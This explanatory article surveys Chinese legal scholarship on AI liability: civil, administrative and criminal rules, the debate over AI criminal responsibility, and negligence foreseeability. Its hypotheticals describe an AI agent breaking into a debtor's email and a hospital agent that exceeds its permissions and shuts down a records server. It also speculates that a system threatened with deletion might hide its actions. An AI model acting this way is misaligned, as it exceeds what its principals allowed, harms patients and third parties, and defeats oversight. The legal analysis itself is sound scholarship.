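# Chinese legal scholarship on AI liability and the prospects for international safety norms

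## Kinds of liability, the actors, and the sources of Chinese law

Chinese legal scholarship on artificial intelligence (AI) liability is concerned with whom Chinese law holds liable when an AI system causes serious harm, and whether other countries would agree. Since about 2017, jurists in China have argued over whether an AI system could itself be a responsible subject, meaning an entity that the law can hold liable and punish, as it can an adult or a company. Those who reject the idea have had to work out which people and companies are liable instead, and on what terms.

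Chinese law currently assigns liability for AI only to people or organisations. China has no statute devoted to AI, so judges apply general law. The Supreme People's Court confirmed the absence of such a statute in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the release that carries its 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes (the 2026 Opinions). Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, observes that the guidance does not treat AI itself as a responsible legal actor. Zhao's comparison with other jurisdictions suggests that they differ at least in method. American courts apply each state's existing doctrines case by case, while the European Union has relied on comprehensive legislation.

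### Criminal, administrative and civil liability

State prosecutors, who in China work for bodies called procuratorates, bring criminal cases. Dang (2026), in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*, reported that prosecutors charged 4,739 people in 2025 in cases related to data security breaches. Prosecutors must prove a statutory offence, including the defendant's state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt. A convicted person can lose their liberty or money, and a court may also bar someone who abused a profession from practising it for three to five years.

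An agency can impose administrative liability without a trial when it finds that a company has broken a regulatory duty. Often the breach need not have harmed anyone, as when a company fails to complete a mandatory filing. The penalty is typically a warning, a fine or an order to suspend a service, and the company can then challenge the decision in court. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, opened a national enforcement campaign against unlawful AI applications. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the campaign's targets included failures to complete mandatory filings with the regulator and to label AI-generated content.

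In a civil case the injured person sues, and only has to show that the harm, a causal link and, under the ordinary rule, the defendant's fault are highly probable. The remedy is mainly money. The *Civil Code of China*, which the national legislature (the National People's Congress) passed in 2020, lists medical expenses, lost earnings and compensation for disability or death (Article 1179). Someone whose safety is in danger can also ask a court to make the defendant remove the danger before any injury occurs (Article 1167).

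One act can bring civil, administrative and criminal liability. If an offender cannot pay both a criminal fine and compensation, Article 36 of the National People's Congress's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) requires the offender to compensate the victim first. The repealed Tort Liability Law, translated in Private Law Theory's *English Translation of Tort Liability Law of P. R. China 2009* (2021), gave compensation the same priority when the act also brought administrative liability, and Article 187 of the Civil Code keeps this rule.

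### When carelessness is a crime

Under Article 14 of the Criminal Law, a person acts with intent if they clearly know that their act will have socially harmful consequences and either hope for those consequences or allow them to occur. Someone who does not want the harm but knows it will occur and allows it is therefore an intentional offender.

Under Article 15, negligence is either carelessness, where a person should have foreseen the harm but did not, or overconfidence, where a person foresaw it but believed it could be avoided. Both forms depend on foreseeability, meaning whether the defendant could have anticipated the harm and in how much detail. Under Article 16, therefore, harm from irresistible or unforeseeable causes is not a crime. Foreseeability is hard to apply to AI because developers often know that a system will make errors of some kind but cannot say which.

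Article 15 also limits criminal liability for negligence to cases where the law specifically provides for it. Article 397, for example, punishes officials whose neglect of duty causes heavy losses with up to three years in prison, or up to seven in especially serious cases. There is no general offence of negligent harm through AI, so a prosecutor has to find an existing article that covers both the conduct and the result. The Supreme People's Court seems content with that restriction. In People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, called for strict punishment of deliberate crimes committed with AI, but caution towards innovative conduct in research and application. He said that courts dealing with such conduct must keep to the offences defined by statute.

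Organisations can commit crimes too, within similar limits. Article 30 makes a company, public institution or state organ criminally liable for an act that the law defines as a crime by an entity. Legislators often extend an offence to organisations by adding a clause, as the National People's Congress did in its article on smuggling waste. Under Article 31, the organisation pays a fine, and the managers and other people directly responsible also face punishment.

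Article 25 limits joint crime to intentional crime, which matters particularly for AI because many parties contribute to a system. If a developer, a hospital and a doctor are each slightly careless, a court cannot combine their carelessness. It must decide separately whether each committed an offence, and it may find that none of them did.

### Three bases of civil liability

Civil law imposes liability for carelessness much more readily. Article 1165 of the Civil Code first sets out fault liability, under which anyone who through fault infringes another person's rights and causes damage is liable, and the claimant must prove the fault. Its second paragraph provides for presumed fault, where the defendant must disprove fault to escape liability. Article 1166 covers strict liability, which Chinese lawyers call no-fault liability and which applies however careful the defendant was. Presumed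 fault and strict liability both require a specific legal provision. Strict liability applies, for instance, to makers of defective products (Article 1202) and operators of civil nuclear facilities (Article 1237).

These bases of liability differ mostly in who loses when nobody can find out what went wrong. The victim loses under fault liability, and the defendant loses under presumed fault. Strict liability does not depend on fault, but the claimant in a product case must still prove a defect and a causal link.

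Under Article 3 of the 2026 Opinions, judges are to apply the fault rule in the first paragraph of Article 1165 to AI cases unless a law clearly provides otherwise. They are to weigh factors such as the system's autonomy and transparency, the precautions taken and those technically possible, and the user's ability to foresee and control the harm. In Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), the law professor Sun Haoliang reads these factors as defining each party's duty of care, meaning the precautions the law expects of someone in that party's position.

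### Developer, provider and user: the missed tumour

Article 2 of the Opinions names the parties among whom courts must divide responsibility. A developer builds an AI model, a provider offers it to others as a service or product, and a user operates it. One company may fill several of these roles. Senior judge Li Jian, quoted in Liu Yan's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), says that responsibility in copyright cases should match each party's control and duty of care.

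Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic system to read scans. The system marks a scan as clear, the radiologist accepts the result, and the patient dies of a tumour that earlier treatment would probably have cured. The company that trained the model is the developer, the firm that supplies it to hospitals is the provider, and the hospital, acting through its radiologist, is the user, while the patient falls into none of these categories.

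The family can first sue the hospital for fault (Article 1218). It must show that the staff fell short of the medical standard of the time (Article 1221), and the hospital has a defence if the tumour would have been hard to find by that standard (Article 1224). The family may well fail. Liu Ruishuang (2025), in *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨*, a journal article on medical AI, points out that Chinese law sets no standard for a reasonable medical AI system and no clear duties for hospitals that use one. A patient who cannot see inside the system would have to prove both that the hospital misused it and that something was wrong with it. If that fails and no other rule applies, the patient bears the loss. Liu calls this a responsibility gap, meaning harm done through an AI system for which existing rules make nobody liable.

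Article 1222 helps the family by presuming that the hospital was at fault if it broke a law or a diagnostic guideline, or hid, lost or falsified the records. Liu would make presumed fault the general rule for highly autonomous medical AI, so hospitals and companies would have to prove that they had met their duties and that the system met a set standard.

Strict liability applies if the system counts as a defective medical device. The family could then claim from the manufacturer or from the hospital, which could recover the money from the manufacturer (Article 1223). But missing this tumour does not obviously make the system defective if it finds 95 in every 100, and a defect is even harder to argue if radiologists working alone find 90. Liu raises a different objection, that the risks of an autonomous system, unlike those of an ordinary product, are not fixed when it goes on sale. He accepts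 product liability for less autonomous systems with foreseeable risks, which may describe many scan readers now in use, so the family might have a strict-liability claim even on his view.

In an administrative case, by contrast, a health regulator could act against a hospital or supplier that broke rules on putting the system into service, even before anyone had missed a tumour. Liu complains that such rules are limited, so hospitals commonly decide for themselves whether to use AI in diagnosis.

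To bring a criminal case, the prosecutor needs an article that punishes negligence, which for medicine is Article 335 of the Criminal Law. It applies to medical staff whose serious irresponsibility causes a patient's death or grave harm to health, and the maximum sentence is three years in prison. It might cover a radiologist who never looked at the scans, but almost certainly not one who checked them properly and still missed a faint shadow. It does not cover the hospital itself or the engineers who built the system. A court could therefore order a hospital to pay the family in full even though nobody had committed a crime.

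### Why liability bears on safety

Liability gives developers a financial reason to be careful. Suppose that extra testing costs a developer 1 million yuan and lowers by two percentage points the chance of an accident that would do 100 million yuan of harm. The testing saves 2 million yuan in expected harm, so it is worth doing, but the developer has a financial reason to do it only if it would have to pay for the accident. Fault liability also requires courts to decide which precautions were reasonable, and their decisions give later developers a standard for their own testing. In People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), members of the Supreme People's Court's adjudication committee have this effect on developers in mind when they speak of restraining the profit impulse of developers and providers so that they take more responsibility for safety. Sun has the opposite worry,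 that excessive liability would suppress innovation. Developers can also end up paying too little. Cheng Zijiao (2026), in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, notes that developers hold the algorithms and platforms hold the operating data, while victims often have no evidence at all. And no company can pay out more than its assets and insurance cover, which weakens the incentive where the possible harm is greatest.

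### Which sources bind a court

Writing on Chinese AI law mixes enacted rules, official guidance and academic proposals, and their titles do not always show which is which. For example, an "opinion" of the Supreme People's Court is a policy document addressed to judges, whereas in American usage an opinion gives a court's reasons for deciding a case. The table lists these sources roughly from most to least authoritative.

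| Source | Issued by | Example | Force in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Civil Code, Criminal Law | Binding |
| Administrative regulation | State Council (the central government) | Network data security regulations in force since 2025 | Binding unless it conflicts with a statute |
| Judicial interpretation | Supreme People's Court, on applying statutes | 2021 interpretation on facial recognition | Binding on lower courts |
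| Agency measures | Ministries and regulators | 2023 measures on generative AI services | Courts refer to them and need not apply one that conflicts with higher law |
| Guiding case | Supreme People's Court | Selected past judgments | Courts must refer to it in similar cases but cannot rest a judgment on it alone |
| Court opinion | Supreme People's Court | The 2026 Opinions | Not formally binding; strong practical authority |
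| Scholars' draft | Academics | Model Artificial Intelligence Law | None |
| Journal article | Individual authors | Liu on medical AI | None |

The lower rows matter more in practice than their rank suggests. Zhao stresses that the 2026 Opinions are neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation and create no new law, yet they set a national benchmark, and a judge who ignored them would risk being overturned on appeal. Past cases also influence judges. China is not a common-law country, where earlier judgments bind later courts, but its top court regularly publishes guiding and typical cases to promote uniform rulings, as China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Summary of the Annual Report* (2025) explains.

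Most rules written specifically for AI are agency measures, which rank well below statutes. Liu thinks they rank too low to control medical algorithms effectively and wants legislation. Legal 500 reports that the State Council's May 2026 work plan calls for faster progress on a comprehensive AI law, although no official draft has appeared. For now, the most complete proposals are scholars' drafts, which do not bind courts.

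## Can an AI system itself be criminally responsible?

An AI system cannot be criminally responsible under current Chinese law, because the Criminal Law covers only people and organisations. A Hangzhou court has also ruled, in a civil case, that AI is not a legal subject. Some scholars think legislators should one day add a category for AI to the Criminal Law, but most do not. Maimaiti Wusiman (2024), in *ChatGPT等生成式人工智能的刑法规制*, complains that criminal lawyers mostly treat generative AI as a tool and see no practical need for separate rules on it.

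Liu Renwen (2020), in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属*, surveyed both sides of this debate and found that they largely agree about systems that have no will. Someone who uses such a system to steal personal data is the offender, and a surgeon who fails to step in when a surgical robot goes wrong may be criminally negligent. The two sides disagree about "strong AI", meaning systems that would form their own intentions and act on them.

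### Liu Xianquan's case for responsibility

Liu Xianquan, a professor of criminal law in Shanghai, is the most prominent supporter of AI responsibility. In a 2019 article, which appeared in Japanese as *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*, he classifies machines by how much they decide for themselves. Ordinary robots, such as cash machines and factory arms, follow fixed instructions. Weak AI, such as a Go program or a self-driving car, learns from data but acts only within the limits of its programming. Strong AI would decide and act on its own consciousness and will. He also estimates how "human" each kind is: 10 to 30 per cent for ordinary robots, perhaps 50 to 70 per cent for weak AI, and 90 per cent or more for strong AI. He offers no way of measuring this, so the figures mainly illustrate his idea that control passes gradually from people to machines.

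Liu Xianquan argues that criminal responsibility follows control. Under Chinese doctrine, responsibility depends on whether an offender could recognise the nature and consequences of an act and could control whether to do it. With an ordinary robot, only the user has those capacities, so the user is liable, just as a killer, not the knife's maker, is liable for a stabbing. With weak AI, the developer's design also shapes what happens, so developers and users can both be liable if they intended the harm or were negligent. Nobody is liable if the harm was unforeseeable. But if a strong AI system decided for itself to do serious harm, outside the scope of its programming, Liu thinks it should be treated as the offender rather than as somebody's tool. A developer or user who took part would be a joint offender.

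It is hard to say when a system that learns has acted "outside the programmed scope", because its developers do not write a list of permitted acts. If the system finds a damaging shortcut that nobody intended, the shortcut is still a product of its training. An unexpected act is therefore poor evidence that the system has a will, which the argument also requires. His account of how a strong system would recognise wrongdoing does not show that it has one either. He says the system would perceive facts through "electronic eyes" and "electronic ears" and judge them by the ethical and legal rules in its program, but a weak system could do that too.

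The penalties he proposes depend on whether the system has a body. For one without a body, a court could order the deletion of the data it needed for the crime, which he compares to cutting off a murderer's hands. A heavier penalty would be to rewrite the program to restrict its learning, so that it could act only under human control. The heaviest would be to delete the program entirely, as a counterpart to the death penalty. A robot with a body could face confinement, during which people would feed it legal and ethical rules again, and a robot that could not be reformed would be destroyed. AI systems could also face fines if the law ever let them own property.

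Liu Xianquan anticipates the objection that all this is premature. He argues that if jurists prepare for strong AI and it never comes, they will have worried for nothing, but if it comes and they have not prepared, people may no longer be able to control it. He gives the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings more weight than the reassurances of technology executives, who have a commercial interest in light regulation. His argument is a good reason to study the question but a weaker reason to legislate, because if the law treated the machine as the offender, a company might blame its system for harm that better testing would have prevented.

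In the abstract of *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* (2024), he still classes newer systems such as ChatGPT as weak AI, but argues that they may change who counts as a responsible subject. He rejects four reasons for ruling them out: they are not human, they are not alive, they have no human brain, and existing penalties do not fit them. He then draws on Kant's idea that people are subject both to natural laws of cause and effect and to moral laws they give themselves. He argues that generative AI may also be subject to both, so one can presume that it may have free will, the most basic condition of responsibility.

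The four replies rebut bad objections, but they provide no evidence that any system has a will. That claim rests on the presumption, which starts from what *may* be true. Such a possibility would not be enough for a prosecutor who had to prove a human defendant's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt.

### Denials that depend on what AI can become

Ye Liangfang (2019), in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？*, argues that no AI system could ever be criminally responsible, mainly because Ye considers strong AI impossible. Ye thinks earlier critics of AI criminal responsibility conceded too much. They used facts about weak AI to rebut a claim about strong AI, and many left open the possibility that a more advanced system might qualify.

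Ye's first premise is that machine cognition is limited. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, succeeded in a single field, and in Ye's view it relied on huge amounts of data and brute computing force. Ye argued that machines lacked common sense, such as knowing that a full paper cup needs a different grip from an empty one. Engineers could not supply it by listing every relevant fact, because the number of combinations would become unmanageable. Ye also saw no way, even in theory, for a machine to discover something new.

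That premise has become less plausible. Language models have picked up much everyday knowledge without anyone listing it, and agents built on them plan and carry out long tasks in many fields. AI systems have also proved mathematical theorems that no person had proved. Duan Weiwen (2024), in *走向通用人工智能之路与人类智能的可塑性重建*, already judged that generative AI had come close to human-level intelligence. Ren Yanjun and Nie Ran (2024), in the abstract of *The Negation of the Subjective Qualification of Criminal Liability of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, gave as their first ground for denying it criminal responsibility that strong AI would be hard to achieve at all. If strong AI means broad competence, legislators should not rely on that forecast.

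Ye's second premise, that no machine can be conscious, is harder to test. Ye argues that people cannot put consciousness into a machine, and that it cannot arise there by itself because human consciousness develops as a person grows up and a machine has no childhood. Ye adds that anything people can switch off has no free will. This does not follow, since a guard's power to lock a prisoner in a cell does not show that the prisoner never had a choice. In *生成式人工智能具有意识吗？*, You Yang and Liu Qi (2024) compared generative AI with the main neuroscientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that it was not conscious, but they also described possible ways it might become so. Their findings support Ye about the systems of 2024 but count against the claim that no machine can ever be conscious. Better performance since then does not settle the question, because a system could be very capable and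 feel nothing.

Zhen Hang (2024), in *人工智能刑法"主体性"否定*, argues instead from AI's lack of understanding. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Zhen argues in the paper's abstract that an AI system is in the same position: it can identify objects, but it cannot connect them with its own conduct or grasp the social meaning of that conduct. Zhen also argues that the system's apparent self-control is human control, because the system is executing an algorithm. No improvement in an AI system's performance could refute this argument, but that also makes the argument awkward for a court to apply, because courts have to infer what human defendants understood from what they said and did.

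Feng Wenjie and Li Yongsheng (2020), in *The Jurisprudence and Philosophical Proof of the Negative Theory of AI Criminal Responsibility Subject*, ask instead what a human being is. In their abstract, they cite the maxim that man is the measure of all things and accuse supporters of AI responsibility of holding a mechanical view of people. They argue that both weak and strong AI are electrically powered products that people can control and should use for human development. But Liu Xianquan doubts that people could control strong AI, so Feng and Li assume part of what they need to show. Their claim that the law should serve people is stronger, though punishing machines might still be justified on that basis if it benefited people.

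### What punishing a machine would achieve

In the subtitle of *Negation of Artificial Intelligence Subject of Criminal Responsibility*, Lu Yu and Deng Wendi (2020) give three grounds for denying that AI can be criminally responsible: qualification, behaviour and penalty. These grounds are separable, because even if a future system had the capacity to be responsible and its conduct counted as an act, there might still be no point in punishing it.

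Ren and Nie argue that even if strong AI arrives, its ability to recognise and control what it does would have no meaning in criminal law, and punishing it would serve neither retribution nor prevention. Retribution gives offenders the blame they deserve. Prevention means stopping the offender from doing it again and deterring everyone else.

Ye argues that punishment cannot deter AI systems because they lack emotions. According to Jeremy Bentham and the German jurist Feuerbach, the law deters people by threatening them with more pain than the pleasure they expect from a crime. Ye's objection is that a machine would neither enjoy the crime nor fear being deleted for it. But a system that plans ahead could treat deletion as an outcome to avoid, and so be deterred without feeling anything. However, the threat would also give it a reason to hide what it had done, and its developer could usually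 change its behaviour more directly by retraining it.

Retribution is the harder problem for supporters. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, points out that service centres delete data, replace programs and scrap devices every day without convicting the device first, and judge the work by whether it fixes the fault. She adds that an ant has more sense of pain than a robot. Liu Renwen raises a similar objection about prevention, asking why, if rewriting a program stops a system from harming people, its designers did not write it that way in the first place.

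Chen Simin and Cai Chang (2024), in *The discussion on the denial of civil subject qualification of artificial intelligence*, observe that AI systems can be copied and so lack the individuality that civil law expects of a person. Copying would also make it hard for a criminal court to punish an AI system. Thousands of identical copies might keep running after the court deleted the one that did the harm, and deleting them all would punish systems that had done nothing.

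Zhen also fears that once the Criminal Law lists deleting data and modifying programs as punishments, someone may apply them to humans. This seems unlikely, but the worry is easier to understand given Liu Xianquan's own comparison with cutting off a murderer's hands, a punishment that does not exist in Chinese law.

These objections could hold even if strong AI were built. They would weaken if there were evidence that a system could understand blame and experience a penalty as a loss, but greater competence alone is not evidence of that.

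### Why companies are different

Supporters have a strong precedent in Chinese law, which convicts companies even though a company cannot be imprisoned and feels nothing. Liu Xianquan notes that the Criminal Law of 1979 left organisations out, partly because its main penalties could not apply to them. As corporate wrongdoing grew, legislators made organisations criminally responsible and punishable by fines. Liu argues that the law first decides what is a crime and then finds a penalty that fits, so the lack of a suitable penalty for AI systems today is only weak evidence against holding them responsible. He adds that a strong AI system, as an individual with its own will, would resemble a human being more closely than a company does.

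The precedent of corporate criminal liability defeats the argument that only living things can be responsible, but it does not show that punishing AI would be useful, because companies respond to punishment through the people in them. Ye notes that a fine costs shareholders money, which pushes them to improve management and compliance. Liu Yanhong argues that a company's criminal intention also comes from people, since its leaders have typically met and decided on the crime. Liu Renwen adds that civil and administrative law recognised companies before criminal law did, and that a company keeps the proceeds of its crime, whereas an AI system owns nothing.

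So strong AI's independence, which makes it look more human than a company, also removes the reason corporate punishment works. If a fine on an AI system reached its owner, it would effectively be a fine on the owner, which the law could impose directly.

Records survive of more than 200 animal trials in European courts between the ninth and nineteenth centuries, including the trial of some rats at Autun in 1522 for eating barley. Supporters of AI criminal responsibility take these trials to show that a legislature can make anything a defendant. Ye replies that the trials died out because an animal cannot connect a trial with what it did, so the verdict changes nothing. This reply is weaker for AI than for animals, since a language model can at least explain the connection in words. But the trials show only that a legal system can punish non-humans, which few critics need to deny.

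### Civil personhood and an insurance fund

Less is at stake in civil law, where a defendant's ability to pay matters more than its capacity for moral judgment. Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, sees no theoretical obstacle to giving AI systems a limited legal personality. Just as a company starts with registered capital, a robot could start with compulsory insurance, taken out when it leaves the factory. Victims would be paid first from the insurance, then from the robot's earnings, which the owner would hold for it. After a payout, the owner could insure the robot again. If insurers refused, the robot would have to withdraw from civil activity, and an owner who let it continue uninsured would share liability for everything it did.

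Shi himself does not think the reform is urgent, because he believes existing law can deal with self-driving cars and AI-generated works. Critics of the reform include Liu Yanhong, who objects that an insurance pool or fund is still human money, so the machine itself bears no liability, and Chen and Cai, who argue that AI has neither independent will nor independent property. Zhang Jiaji, Tie Yiran and Zhou Xin (2025) would require producers of automated driving systems to insure them, without making AI a legal subject.

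This last proposal shows that Shi's scheme would protect victims through the insurance, not through the robot's legal personality. Personality would mainly shield the owner, since a victim whose losses exceeded the robot's insurance and earnings might have nobody else to sue. Sun Na (2024), in *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考*, proposes a version that keeps a human closer to the liability, treating an AI system like a person of limited civil capacity, such as an older child, with a human as its guardian. European legislators considered a similar idea called electronic personality.

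### Is the debate about a false problem?

Liu Yanhong also argues that much of this literature should not exist. After a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, jurists began to write about robots that kill. That robot repeated a set process and could not think for itself, so it was automated but not autonomous. If such a machine counts as AI, she writes, lawyers might as well have studied AI when tractors injured farmers. Some authors discussed theft from cash machines as an AI problem, although China had used cash machines since 1987.

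Liu Yanhong also criticises the supporters' foreign examples. Saudi Arabia gave citizenship in 2017 to Sophia, a humanoid robot, and Liu Xianquan cites this in favour of recognising AI, while admitting that Sophia is far from having a will. Liu Yanhong calls it a publicity stunt in a country that restricted the rights of actual women. She also sees a paradox in legislating for strong AI, because systems that were cleverer than people and free of their control would have no reason to accept human laws and might make laws for people instead.

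Her criticism of the evidence is convincing, because an industrial accident and a publicity stunt cannot show that a machine deserves punishment. It is less convincing as a reason to drop the subject. Liu Renwen, who also rejects AI responsibility, replies that the danger is real and cites fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. He argues that existing doctrine works for systems that depend closely on people, but works poorly when a highly autonomous system causes harm that careful people could not have foreseen in detail. Punishing those people would breach the principle of no punishment without blame.

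He proposes a preventive measure that assigns no blame. If evidence showed that a particular system had seriously harmed people and would continue to do so, the judicial authorities could take expert advice and remove the danger by technical means. They might delete or rewrite the same program that Liu Xianquan would "punish", but they would not first have to prove that it had a mind. Wang Chao (2025), in *Legal Response to AI Autonomous Crime*, similarly argues for prevention over punishment.

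Even Liu Xianquan, writing with Dong Wenkai in *行刑二元* (2024), turns to prevention for today's generative AI. They would start with administrative law, including risk-graded controls and a review before systems enter the market, and add new criminal offences afterwards. Only people and companies could carry out these duties, so Liu is much closer to his opponents in his practical proposals than in his theory.

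### An actor without responsibility

Wu Yisen (2025), in *The Behavioral Subject Theory Approach to Liability Attribution for AI-Related Crimes*, looks for a position between the two camps. Wu argues in the abstract that treating AI as a responsible subject makes it unclear when the theory should start to apply, while treating it as a tool ignores its autonomy. Wu proposes separating who acts from who is responsible, two ideas that the term "subject of a crime" conflates. The law already separates them for children. If an adult sends a ten-year-old to steal a phone, the child takes the phone, but only the adult can be guilty.

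Wu argues that an AI system can be an actor by applying the social theory of the act, under which conduct matters to criminal law because of its social significance. An AI system's conduct can then count as an act if the system is aware at the time and the conduct is socially equivalent to a human's. As long as the legislature does not recognise AI as a responsible subject, the people behind it bear liability in its place.

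Suppose a company tells an AI agent to recover a debt, and the agent breaks into the debtor's email account. If the agent is a tool, the company committed the break-in, and the court asks only whether the company intended it or was negligent. Under Wu's theory, the agent is a participant that went beyond the plan. The court could then apply the rules for an accomplice who commits a further crime the others had not agreed to, along with the rules on negligent supervision and on how far one person may rely on another to behave properly. Compared with the tool theory, this might reduce the company's liability if it had good reason to trust the agent, and increase it if it had ignored earlier break-ins.

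These questions are more precise, but courts would have trouble reaching them under this theory. It requires awareness at the time of the act, so courts would face the same uncertainty about machine minds that Wu raises against the responsible-subject theory. Joint crime also requires at least two people acting intentionally, and a court would have to stretch that rule to include a machine. Holding people liable in the machine's place would conflict with Articles 14 to 16 of the Criminal Law if they neither intended the harm nor were negligent, and would add little to the ordinary rules if intent or negligence were required.

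Zhang Zhihui and Chen Zhengxiang (2026) also loosen the concept of an act, but tie it more firmly to an intention. In *从具身到离身*, they write about brain-computer interfaces, through which a person could do harm without moving. They define an act as a harmful change in the outside world that someone brings about, on the basis of an intention, through technology they directly control. The debt collector's break-in fits this definition poorly, because the company neither intended it nor directly controlled the agent at that moment.

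Yu Runzhi (2024), in *Criminal Liability for Artificial Intelligence Autonomous Decision-Making Intervention in Infringement Processes*, avoids the question of the machine's status. Yu argues in the paper's abstract that an autonomous decision by an AI system does not break the legal link between a person's conduct and the harm. A court has to establish afterwards that the person's conduct was in fact connected with the harmful decision, but it need not explain the whole model. Prosecutors can therefore pursue the people involved without any finding about machine awareness, which makes Yu's approach easier to use than Wu's theory. It is also consistent with Zhou Guangquan's view, in *Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that using AI technology always involves people, so the law of negligence has to deal with people and machines acting together.

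## When a person is criminally negligent for harm done through AI

If an AI system cannot be guilty of a crime, a prosecutor has to show what a particular person did wrong. In a negligence case, the prosecutor must prove that the person owed a duty of care, could have foreseen and avoided the harm, breached that duty, and thereby caused the harm. Each of these is harder to prove when a system keeps learning after release or when nobody can explain its decisions.

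In a hypothetical case, a developer builds an AI agent to maintain hospitals' computer systems. In 10,000 trial tasks, the agent takes five unauthorised actions, such as giving itself access to a folder, but none causes damage. The developer's release manager approves it for sale. At one hospital, the agent shuts down the server that holds patient records while freeing up storage. Doctors cannot see that a patient is allergic to an antibiotic, and she dies.

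Even at the invented failure rate of 1 in 2,000 tasks, an agent given 40 tasks a day by each of 100 hospitals will take about two unauthorised actions a day. If 1 in 1,000 of those actions disables a clinical system (also an invented figure), one of the hospitals will lose a system about every 500 days. The developer can therefore expect an accident eventually, but cannot say where it will happen or what the agent will be doing at the time.

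### What the duty of care requires

A developer looking for a definite standard of care will mostly find industry standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization and its German counterpart, DIN. Chu Chencheng (2018) warns in *人工智能时代刑法归责的走向* that a developer who meets these standards may still be criminally negligent. Private bodies write them, often without a clear procedure for choosing the drafters, and the standards do not protect exactly the same interests as criminal law. Under one DIN standard, for example, someone working beside a robot must put up with an injury that draws no blood, whereas in criminal law the seriousness of the injury matters, whether or not there is blood. A developer who sincerely thought that meeting the standard was enough would still have breached the duty of care, though Chu accepts that this belief might show that the developer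 did not know they were acting unlawfully.

Liu and Xu, in *The Structural Dilemma of AI-Driven Cybercrime* (2026), suggest borrowing the test of reasonable care from product liability. A court would consider the safety measures the industry accepts, the misuse a developer could foresee and the precautions it could afford. They concede that AI is changing too fast for industry standards to settle, and question whether courts can judge technical safeguards. In the hospital case, a court would have to decide whether one unauthorised action in 2,000 tasks was acceptable for an agent that can switch off servers. A breach of a regulatory duty could help prove fault, but a regulator may not have set any limit on such actions.

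### How much a person must be able to foresee

Article 15 of the Criminal Law does not say how detailed a person's foresight must be, and Chinese scholars disagree about this.

The dominant view, according to Wei Chao (2024) in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*, requires specific foresight, meaning that the defendant must have been able to foresee the particular result and the essential part of the chain of events leading to it. This protects people from punishment for bad luck, but it is hard to apply to a machine that learns. Chu retells a case discussed by the German scholar Jan Joerden, in which a navigation device told a driver in thick fog to turn right where there was no bridge, and he and his passenger drowned in the Rhine. The maker of an ordinary device could have foreseen wrong directions in fog and programmed it to avoid them. If the device had instead gone on learning and chosen the turn on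 its own, Chu thinks specific foresight would be nearly impossible.

The unease theory requires much less, only that a reasonable person would have felt vaguely worried and taken precautions. The theory comes from Japan, where courts applied it after arsenic in Morinaga powdered milk poisoned thousands of infants in 1955. The factory's staff might not have predicted arsenic, but they had reason to worry about the untested industrial chemical they put into baby food. Applied to AI, the theory would make almost any harm foreseeable, because anyone can imagine an autonomous machine hurting somebody. Chu therefore rejects such an abstract standard, and adds that society accepts cars and nuclear power even though they are statistically dangerous too.

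Zhou Guangquan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, proposed a middle position in July 2026. In his view, a developer need only have been able to foresee a low-degree danger, which is less certain than specific foresight requires and hard to tie to a particular event, but a mere sense of unease is not enough. Zhou wants to encourage innovation while preventing major accidents, and he treats foresight mainly as a precondition for the duty to avoid harm.

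A low-degree danger differs only slightly from unease, so a court would need a way to tell them apart. The obvious way is to look for evidence, such as a worrying test result or an incident involving a similar system, that points to a danger in this system. Unease could come simply from the system being new. The table applies this reading to the hospital agent and covers only whether the harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone was guilty.

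| What the tests showed | Specific foresight | Unease | Low-degree danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unauthorised actions in 10,000 tasks | No | Probably | Probably not, if the testing was adequate |
| Five unauthorised actions, all harmless | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| The agent shut down a server in a mock hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The invented case is in the middle row. If negligence requires specific foresight, the release manager could argue that opening a folder gave no warning that the agent would disable a server, let alone that a patient would die. Under Zhou's account, that defence would probably fail, because the tests had shown that the agent sometimes exceeded its authority and the developer knew that hospitals would use it.

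Zhou's account and the unease theory lead to different results in the top row, but the difference depends on what counts as adequate testing. Even if an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, there would be more than one unauthorised action a day across the 100 hospitals. A developer might therefore need to run many more tests on an agent that can shut down servers than on one that only drafts letters.

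Specific foresight may be less strict in practice than it sounds, since Wei points out that its supporters relax it when they apply it. The Japanese scholar Nishida Noriyuki requires foresight of a specific result, yet he relaxed this in a case where a guest smoking in bed started a hotel fire that killed 32 people. He did not ask whether the hotel's representative could have foreseen the cause of the fire. Because the hotel had no sprinklers, he thought it was enough that deaths were foreseeable if a fire broke out. An event is easier to call foreseeable when a court describes it more generally, so a prosecutor could similarly describe the hospital accident as "the agent exceeds its authority and disables something important".

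Wei would drop the requirement of specific foresight. He argues that even intentional crimes require the defendant to know only the essential part of the causal chain, so negligence cannot require more. He thinks it is enough that a manufacturer could recognise that it was creating an impermissible danger. He denies that this amounts to the unease theory, because road-safety rules already describe the situations in which accidents tend to happen, and a manufacturer that breaks one knows what kind of danger it is creating. This reply is weaker for a general-purpose agent, which may have no comparable rules.

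Requiring specific foresight also raises a practical objection, because a developer might foresee less by testing less. Zhou's account addresses this by giving the developer a duty to find out what the risks are.

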